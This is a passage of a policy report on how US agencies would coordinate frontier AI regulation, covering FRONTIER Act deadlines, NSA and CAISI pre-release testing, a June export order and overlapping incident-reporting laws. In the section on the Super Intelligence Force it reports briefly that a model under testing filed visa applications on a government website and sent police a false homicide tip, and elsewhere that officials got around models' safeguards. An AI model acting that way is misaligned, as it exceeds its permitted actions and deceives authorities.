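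A developer could then sue. The judge would consider whether the statute authorizes the rule, whether the agency followed the required procedure and whether its reasons are sound. The judge can suspend the rule while the case continues, and can set it aside if it has a serious defect. Judges normally look only at the record the agency compiled when it wrote the rule, so even good advice from the NSA would do little to help Commerce in court if it never entered the record.

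### Fitting the steps into 180 days

The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to issue the framework rule. Under Executive Order 12866, OIRA may take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final rule, and the order generally expects a comment period of at least 60 days. Together, these steps could take 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments. The order cuts OIRA's limit to 45 days if it has already reviewed the same information and nothing material has changed. Applying that limit to the final rule would reduce the total to 195 days, which still exceeds the bill's deadline.

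OIRA's limits are maximums, however, and it can work much faster when the White House wants a rule. The order also requires an agency facing a legal deadline to follow the normal procedure only as far as practicable. A schedule that met the FRONTIER Act's deadline might look like this.

| Step | Usual allowance | Possible schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and early consultation | No fixed limit | 45 days |
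| OIRA review of the proposal | Up to 90 days | 20 days |
| Public comment | At least 60 days | 30 days |
| Answering comments and revising | No fixed limit | 50 days |
| OIRA review of the final rule | Up to 90 days | 20 days |
| Publication and delays | No fixed limit | 15 days |
| Total | 240 days for the three steps with set periods | 180 days |

Forty-five days is very little time for an office that would start with no staff. The office would probably have to borrow people from CAISI or adapt the requirements that California and New York already impose. Adapting those requirements would be quick, and developers would know what to expect, but the federal minimum would then be close to what developers already do.

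The 20-day reviews would do the most damage to coordination. Before publication, the security and health agencies could count on seeing the draft only when OIRA circulates it. An agency might have ten days to find the right expert, write a response and clear it with its lawyers.

A 30-day comment period is probably lawful, since the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs rule-making, sets no minimum. The largest developers have lawyers who could meet almost any deadline, but most university researchers and small charities don't, so a short period would mean that a larger share of the comments came from the companies the rule is meant to control.

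The Under Secretary could also try to skip advance comment. The bill text on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website requires the ordinary procedure of the 1946 act, which allows an agency with "good cause" to issue an interim rule that takes effect at once and invite comments afterward. But courts have usually refused to treat a statutory deadline as good cause by itself, so developers would have an easy argument against such a rule in court.

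Agencies can save time most safely at the start of the process. If specialists from the NSA and the Energy Department helped write the first draft, they would have less to object to during OIRA's review. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012) recommends this kind of early, continuous consultation, before agencies settle on their positions. It also recommends that the agency with the duty to consult help pay for the joint technical team. Congress could help by staggering the deadlines. As introduced, the bill sets the same 180-day deadline for three sets of rules (on frameworks, on licensing verifiers and on which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties) and for two confidential reporting systems.

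Agencies often miss deadlines like these. By the law firm Davis Polk's count, regulators had missed 172 of the 279 Dodd-Frank Act rule-making deadlines that had passed by July 2013, three years after the act became law. The usual remedy is a lawsuit in which a judge sets a new schedule.

A delay would affect the FRONTIER Act's two main rules differently. Companies that are already large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the framework rule. If the rule came out on day 300 and took effect on day 330, they would have 35 days to comply, or only five if the rule needed the longer 60-day wait. They would work from the list in the statute and make corrections later. But the very large developers' duty to hire a licensed verifier would start a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with room for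 clients. Each month of delay in the licensing rule would therefore postpone outside assessment of the biggest developers by about a month, and those developers would have little reason to sue over the delay.

### Memoranda of understanding

Agencies that expect to work together repeatedly can sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on who will do what. Commerce and the NSA might use one to settle how quickly the NSA must respond to a draft, who may see a developer's secrets and who decides when the two agencies disagree. A memorandum costs little and needs no vote in Congress. According to ACUS, hundreds are in force between agencies with related duties.

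Memoranda between agencies are hard to enforce. Some are legally binding, but agencies very rarely sue each other, and a company or citizen can seldom go to court when an agency breaks one. If the NSA kept missing its deadline, Commerce could do little except complain to the White House. Memoranda also go out of date. In several of the cases behind its 2012 recommendation, ACUS found agencies replacing old agreements, often ones that an earlier administration had negotiated.

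The 2012 recommendation suggested that agreements include measures of progress and expiry dates, so that the signers would have to decide whether to renew. In 2026 ACUS repeated both suggestions. It added that each agency should name an official to manage the agreement, that the text should include a procedure for disputes, and that agencies should list on their websites any agreements that affect the public. It also observed that the government still has no uniform framework for negotiating or monitoring such agreements.

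Even agencies with a long history of conflict use memorandums of understanding. In March 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission signed one with its fellow markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to end duplicate registrations and what the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called "regulatory turf wars" (A&O Shearman, *SEC And CFTC Enter Memorandum Of Understanding To Promote Cross Agency Collaboration*, 2026). The memorandum may work well while both agencies' leaders want it to, but it probably won't keep the agencies cooperating if their successors fall out.

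### Joint rules for cars

A joint rule is a stronger commitment, because it binds companies and the agencies can't quietly drop it. The best-known example began in 2009, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing to limit greenhouse gases from cars under the Clean Air Act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already set fuel economy standards under an energy statute. A car that burns less fuel emits less carbon dioxide, so carmakers were about to have two federal regulators for nearly the same engineering problem.

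President Obama announced a joint program in May 2009. The agencies proposed the rule that September and signed the final version, which covered model years 2012 to 2016, on April 1, 2010. The process took more than ten months, with strong White House support and the carmakers' consent. ACUS notes that a White House energy and climate office got credit for bringing the two agencies together.

The two standards were aligned but not identical. By 2016 the EPA's was equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon and NHTSA's was 34.1, mainly because the EPA could give carmakers credit for better air conditioners and NHTSA, under its statute, could not. Joint rule-making gives neither agency powers that it lacks on its own. If Commerce wrote an AI rule jointly with the FDA, the FDA's part could still cover only medical products.

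The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the partnership in early 2010, found that it had improved the agencies' analysis and recommended that they continue it. A federal appeals court upheld the EPA's half of the rule in 2012. The same year, the agencies issued a second joint rule for cars up to model year 2025.

The partnership broke down after a change of administration. In 2018 the agencies jointly proposed weaker standards, which they finished in 2020, but NHTSA did most of the modeling. EPA engineers criticized the modeling during OIRA's review, and one asked for the EPA's name and logo to be removed from the analysis. This became public when the agencies placed the correspondence in the rule's docket. From 2021 the agencies issued their standards separately, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

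For about a decade, joint rules spared carmakers from conflicting federal standards, but they did less to protect the quality of the agencies' analysis. Readers may assume that both agencies named on a rule examined the evidence, but in 2018 one agency's experts asked to have its name removed. A joint AI rule would carry the same risk if, for example, Commerce adopted an NSA analysis that Commerce staff had been unable to check.

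### Shared guidance for banks

Bank regulators have tried a lighter form of cooperation, joint guidance. In April 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on "model risk" that described how a bank should test and control its quantitative methods, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, did not adopt the guidance until June 2017.

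All three agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new version to matter most to organizations with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The guidance is openly unenforceable, but the OCC and FDIC describe this slightly differently. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failure to comply will not lead to criticism from bank supervisors. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone" to the same sentence, which leaves its examiners more room to raise the failure alongside another problem.

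The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider them novel and quickly changing. The agencies said they would soon ask the public for information on how banks use them. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) observed in September that the agencies had spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

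Later in 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) lists sixteen areas to consider, including testing, cybersecurity and human oversight, and bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need closer control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This advice is useful, but joint guidance is meant to ensure that a bank's treatment does not depend on which agency supervises it. For generative AI, that will happen only if the Federal Reserve and the FDIC take a similar approach.

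The agencies took fifteen years to replace the 2011 guidance, and the new text left out the technology that was changing fastest. Agencies can update guidance without the long procedure for a rule, but getting three of them to agree may have taken up much of the time that this saved. A fourth regulator, which oversees credit unions, did not join the 2026 guidance. GAO had recommended in May 2025 that that regulator update its own guidance on models.

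### Task forces and GAO's findings

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and develop tests for dangers such as AI helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

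TRAINS brought together much of the expertise that the FRONTIER Act leaves out, but it can't issue a rule, and no statute guarantees its funding or requires agencies to stay in it. Its main value to rule-writers would be practical, because an Under Secretary with 45 days to produce a draft would know whom to call.

GAO has long criticized agencies for coordinating too casually when they write rules. In a 2011 report that ACUS cites, it reviewed nine financial regulators carrying out the Dodd-Frank Act and found that seven had no written policies for coordinating on rules. In 2023 it drew on its experience to list eight leading practices, including agreeing on common outcomes, clarifying roles and putting agreements in writing.

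AI has given agencies more bodies and duties to keep track of. In September 2025, GAO counted 94 AI-related requirements in laws, orders and guidance that applied to or affected the whole government, along with ten federal oversight and advisory groups.

Executive Order 14110 gave the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and report to the Department of Homeland Security. The agencies turned in their assessments, and in a December 2024 review GAO checked 17 of them against six basic steps of risk assessment. None fully covered all six. Most did not fully identify the risks, and none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. The department's guidance and template were partly at fault, and GAO recommended that the department update them. An agency that has 180 days to write a rule could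 easily meet its deadline the same way, by leaving out the hardest part of the work.

### Presidential control and the courts

Until 2025, independent commissions such as the FTC did not have to send their rules to OIRA. If Commerce and the FTC had both written requirements for guarding model weights, OIRA could have reviewed only the Commerce version. In February 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended the review to independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. A conflict between the Commerce and FTC rules would now reach OIRA before either took effect.

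The Supreme Court has since given the president much more control over the commissions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, it held by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the president to removing FTC commissioners for causes such as neglect or misconduct, overruling the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. The president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal, in a ruling that the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls narrow, because the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

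Agencies can coordinate more easily when the president can fire all their leaders, but that coordination is less useful because a commissioner who thinks a safety rule is too weak has a strong reason to keep quiet. The decision weakens the case for having an independent commission regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit the president's influence through procedure, for example by requiring a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the minority party would have to agree. That would make a commission even slower and could leave it unable to act.

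*Slaughter* left open whether the president may directly fire an official appointed by a department head, as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be. The power to remove traditionally goes with the power to appoint, so the Commerce Secretary would hold it. If later courts extend *Slaughter* to such officials, a president could dismiss the Under Secretary during a rule-making even if the Secretary objected.

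*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, changed less where several agencies apply the same law, because courts had often declined to defer in those cases anyway. A judge may still give some weight to a reading that an agency adopted when the statute was new and has kept ever since. If two agencies read the same words differently, each reading is less persuasive, so they have a practical reason to settle the meaning in a joint rule before anyone sues.

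The Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would all have to interpret the FRONTIER Act. Within the executive branch, Executive Order 14215 makes the president's and the Attorney General's legal interpretations controlling, so Commerce could not publicly take another view. State attorneys general do not work for the president, so one of them could argue for a broader meaning of "catastrophic risk," and the judge would not have to defer to either side.

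Commerce would have a stronger legal basis for the minimum requirements themselves, because the bill expressly directs the Under Secretary to set them and *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate such choices. ACUS advises an agency in this position to identify the delegation and its limits in the rule's preamble, the explanation that accompanies the text.

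## How security agencies and the Commerce Department test frontier models

The federal government already tests some frontier models before their public release. Developers hand over their models voluntarily, so agencies have not had to propose a regulation, answer comments on it or defend their methods in court. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has had testing agreements with developers since 2024. A newer process, run mainly by the security agencies, comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

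### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order assigns the work jointly to the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). The section covers only hacking, and the Treasury is responsible for the financial sector's cybersecurity. The three departments had 60 days, until August 1, and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements among the three lead departments, so the White House would have to settle them.

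Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other parts of the Defense Department. The clause doesn't require the director to consult NIST or the Treasury on this determination. NIST, the government's main measurement agency, therefore advises on how to build the test but has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set.

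The clause is ambiguous about the extent of the NSA's power. Read strictly, it says that the director determines the threshold but does not specify who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the clause as giving the director both jobs. That is probably right in practice, since the order does not assign anyone else to apply the threshold.

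Clause (b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners," with protections for trade secrets and against leaks;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

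The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could start testing on August 2, about two months before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The clause also has no provision for a bad result. If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, it could tell the developer, but nothing in section 3 would let it delay the release.

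Clause (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because it does not restrict what officials can do under other laws, and section 5 preserves all existing agency powers. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if the NSA wrongly designated its model.

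Three days later Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs these agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals." Any system they adopt must be reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI technology, which could include joint testing. The NSA therefore evaluates the models of developers that it also helps with security and whose models it wants to use.

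### What changed between the May draft and the signed order

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between that draft and the signed order. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. It also has the lead agencies go through the Secretary of Commerce instead of consulting the director of NIST directly.

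The first change was a concession to developers. A 90-day wait could have used up much of a model's lead over its competitors. The resulting 30-day wait was much closer to what industry wanted than to the draft.

The second change is harder to interpret. It puts the Secretary of Commerce between the security agencies and NIST's experts, so the Secretary could shape the experts' advice or hold it back. That might have been a victory for Commerce. But the order also refers to the NSA and CISA through the heads of their departments, so a lawyer may have just been making the text consistent.

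The NSA's role seems to have stayed the same through the negotiations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had delayed the order only to see "practically the same document" signed. BGR is a lobbying firm, but the differences it lists between the two versions support his view. Developers got more time, and Commerce gained at most a stronger advisory role.

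### The export order of June 12

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12 the government told the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The Commerce Department issued the directive after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complied but disputed the rationale. The company said the government had given no specific details of its security concern (Reuters (2026), in *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*).

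Commerce used its export powers, so the order applied even to foreign nationals working in California. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic took both models offline, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company presumably had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality.

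The legal basis was open to question. In earlier advice on cloud computing, Commerce had generally not treated a customer's remote use of software as an export, because the software stays on the provider's machines. People who use Fable 5 through a website never receive the model's weights. Anthropic complied, which left the issue unresolved. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review.

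The episode did not breach clause (c), because Commerce was using a different law, but it changed what "voluntary" means. Under the executive order, Commerce is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult. Yet Commerce took a released model off the market while those agencies were still designing a process that could not stop one. A company might now submit its next model early, to learn of any objection before customers depend on it, or it might avoid the testers, because anything they find could become grounds for an export order.

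The case also supports testing before release. If the NSA had seen the models a month earlier, Anthropic might have been able to fix the weakness before release. But the framework was not due until August, so the government had no agreed way to ask to see them early.

### The framework that nobody published

The agencies finished the framework on time. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

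The order explains only part of this secrecy. It requires a classified benchmarking process but describes the framework only as voluntary. A voluntary framework would mostly contain administrative terms, such as how a developer applies, who handles the model and how the government protects it. Some of those terms could be sensitive, but it is hard to see why all of them would be, especially since the White House was willing to discuss the framework with companies.

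Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text of the AI testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The first release of documents ran to 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn from it only that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the U.S. chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

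Marcus calls the framework a secret way of deciding which models companies may release. That overstates the order, since section 3 gives no one a veto. After June, though, a developer could reasonably worry that a bad test result would lead to an order under some other law.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A large company that knows the terms can plan its release around them, while a small one has to guess. Developers who publish their models' weights have an additional problem. Anyone can copy the weights once they are out, so the weeks before release may be the only time when a test could change anything.

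### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access to new models and research on how to evaluate and reduce safety risks, a much broader scope than hacking alone.

The center published some early results jointly with its British counterpart, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. On one set of public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model tested. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no agreement with the company because anyone can download the models.

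| | Executive order process | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA | The Commerce Department, through NIST |
| What it tests | Hacking ability | A range of risks, including biology and hacking |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after public release |
| Who gets the results | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | The developer, and sometimes the public |

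In theory the two channels could complement each other, because the NSA has the classified knowledge and CAISI can cover other dangers and publish what it finds. But the order does not name CAISI or explain how its work fits in, so a developer might have to submit the same model twice. If the NSA found a model unremarkable at hacking but CAISI found that it could help someone make a pathogen, the model would not be "covered," and the order's early-access arrangements would not apply to it.

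CAISI has also struggled to do its part. Its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026)). The head of NIST has been acting director since. The center stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The center's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

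The two channels are now coming together in the White House. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

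Kratsios and Cairncross are also among the officials the NSA must consult about its threshold. If CAISI and the NSA disagreed about a model, the same two people would hear both views, which should make coordination easier but would also make it easier for the White House to suppress an inconvenient finding. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute results to suit the industry, while others argued that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen. Regular publication would be the simplest evidence that officials had not altered or muted results, but the center has stopped publishing.

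### From voluntary to "not optional"

In early October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Within a week, it had to deal with an incident involving Anthropic. The company told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. Officials processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

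On October 9 the force responded that all AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the September accord, which is not legally binding.

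*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these companies. The people behind it have some legal tools. Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's co-chairs, is chairman of the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving the public. Another co-chair is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, which buys AI systems. A developer that ignored the directive might lose contracts or face an investigation on other grounds. As with the June export order, this pressure would come from outside the voluntary process and would be hard for a company to predict.

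### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts can catch a mistake. The designation determines which models the government asks to see. A threshold that was too high would let dangerous models through without a request, and one that was too low would give a small team too many models to test.

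The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are nonprofits that do long-term work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services.

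This would make the assessors independent of the companies, but less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centers that the federation names, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A center might hesitate to tell its main client that the client's benchmark was poor, so one of the Energy Department's laboratories might be a better choice. The extra step would also take time, and an assessor that needed ten days would use a third of the longest period the order allows.

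The NSA's history gives outsiders some reason to want a check on the agency. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had helped design. In 2013 press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in the method, and NIST then advised people to stop using it. The NSA's interest in breaking into foreign systems could likewise tempt it to keep secret what it learns about a model's hacking abilities.

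There are still serious arguments for secrecy. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and the scores would mean little. A detailed report on what a model can attack would help criminals until someone fixed the weaknesses. Foreign governments could learn which of their methods the NSA knows about. Companies would be reluctant to hand over unreleased models if competitors might read the results. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting so much sensitive material in federal systems makes those systems a target.

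These arguments apply to the questions, the threshold and the detailed results, but they are much weaker for the procedure. The government has faced the same choice with software flaws that it discovers and might want to exploit. In 2017 the White House published the rules by which agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker, including which agencies take part and what they must consider, while individual decisions stay secret. The same approach could work for the August framework. The federation's other proposal is similar. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hospital or power company cannot currently tell whether it would qualify.

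### What states and civilian regulators can see

The order lets the agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but it does not mention states or the regulators of particular industries. California and New York require large developers to publish accounts of how they assess catastrophic risks. A state attorney general who suspected that one of these accounts was false would want to compare it with the federal results. Even if the NSA had found the model dangerous and told the developer, the attorney general would not know, and might not know that the model had been tested.

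Federal civilian regulators can have a similar difficulty. For example, a bank might want to use a covered model to check its software, and its supervisor would have to judge whether the bank can contain the model. The Treasury helps lead the process, but the order gives the supervisor no right to see the test. An official with a security clearance could perhaps read the result, but would have trouble using it in a public rule or in court.

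The order requires CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to find flaws in software, confirm them and help distribute the patches. The Treasury made no specific request for money to run it in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. A county water utility can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw. It is in a worse position if it receives the model itself, because the NSA may have designated that model for the harm it could do to a water utility.

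An unclassified summary, like the ones ACUS suggests for secret evidence in rule-making, would solve part of this problem. For a model test, it could consist of the model's name, the dates, the kinds of ability tested and whether the testers found a serious problem that the developer had not fixed. An attorney general could use this to decide whether to open an investigation, and could then demand the developer's own records under state law. CAISI would be well placed to write the summary because it has published evaluations before and its staff work with both developers and security agencies. It would need permission from the White House officials its leaders now report to.

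## What happens when agencies' powers overlap

Before release, a frontier model may go to the NSA or CAISI for testing. After release, it falls under the agencies that regulate the industries where people use it. A hospital, a carmaker, a bank and a phone company could all build the same model into their products, and each has a different regulator.

### One model, many regulators

Most sector regulators get their authority over AI from what a product is for. The model inside it hardly matters to their jurisdiction.

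- Medicine. Software is a medical device, and so under the FDA, if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 statute exempts some software that only advises a doctor who can check its reasoning, but not software that analyzes scans. The same model could therefore need FDA clearance to read X-rays and none to book appointments.
- Cars. NHTSA can order a recall over software as well as over brakes. In December 2023, after a NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the way its Autopilot system checks that drivers are paying attention.
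- Credit. Bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforce a statute that entitles rejected loan applicants to the main reasons. A lender can't excuse itself by pointing out that its model didn't give any.
- Phone calls. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. Later that year it fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that imitated President Biden.
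- Investments. The SEC settled with two investment advisers in 2024, for $400,000 in total, over false claims about their use of AI.

The FTC can act in several of these fields too, although its statute exempts banks and phone carriers.

These powers mostly apply to the company that sells or uses the finished product, and that company may know little about the model inside it. If the same flawed model is used in both medical imaging and lending, the FDA might hear about a misread scan and a bank examiner about odd loan refusals. Neither agency is responsible for finding out that the two problems have the same cause.

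### Reporting a compromised hospital model

Suppose attackers break into a frontier developer's systems, copy a model's weights and alter the version used in a software company's product for reading chest scans. The product misses a collapsed lung, and a patient nearly dies. The attackers also read the records of 2,000 patients. The developer, the software company and the hospital all learn of this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. The table treats the FRONTIER Act and a pending CISA rule as if they were in force.

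| Law | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer tells law enforcement | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | March 2 | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer tells the Commerce Department | 72 hours | March 4 | Bill |
| California SB 53 | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk) | March 16 (March 2) | In force |
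| New York RAISE Act | Developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | March 4 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer tells the state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours (24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk) | March 4 (March 2) | Signed; most of it takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| CISA's incident rule | Hospital tells CISA | 72 hours (24 hours after paying a ransom) | March 4 | Under White House review |
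| FDA device reporting | Hospital tells the software company, and the FDA too if the patient dies | 10 working days | March 15 | In force |
| FDA device reporting | Software company tells the FDA | 30 days (5 working days if the public needs urgent protection) | March 31 (March 8) | In force |
| SEC disclosure rule | Any listed company tells investors, if the incident is material to it | 4 business days after deciding that it is material | March 5, if it decides at once | In force |
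| HIPAA, the health privacy law | Hospital tells patients and the health department | 60 days | April 30 | In force |

One attack could thus produce reports to ten government offices, six of them from the developer alone. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, doubts that most frontier developers have a working process for reporting an incident to a state official within 72 hours of detecting it.

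Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read to mean that the reporting duty begins a year later, along with the safety frameworks, so a developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* treats the 24-hour notice as separate from the 72-hour report, so a dangerous incident requires both. New York's law takes effect on the same day as most of the Illinois act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

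CISA's rule has taken much longer. Congress ordered it in March 2022, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. The agency published a proposal in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and sent that rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 10, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The 2024 proposal covered hospitals with at least 100 beds. The text of the final rule isn't public yet, and it might not cover them.

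The laws also differ on when the reporting period starts. In Illinois it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER Act uses the same test. In California the period starts on discovery. In New York, the governor's message on signing the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said it starts once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. If officials apply the New York law as the message describes it, a developer that finds suspicious log entries on Monday and confirms a theft a week later might already be late in Illinois and still have three days in New York.

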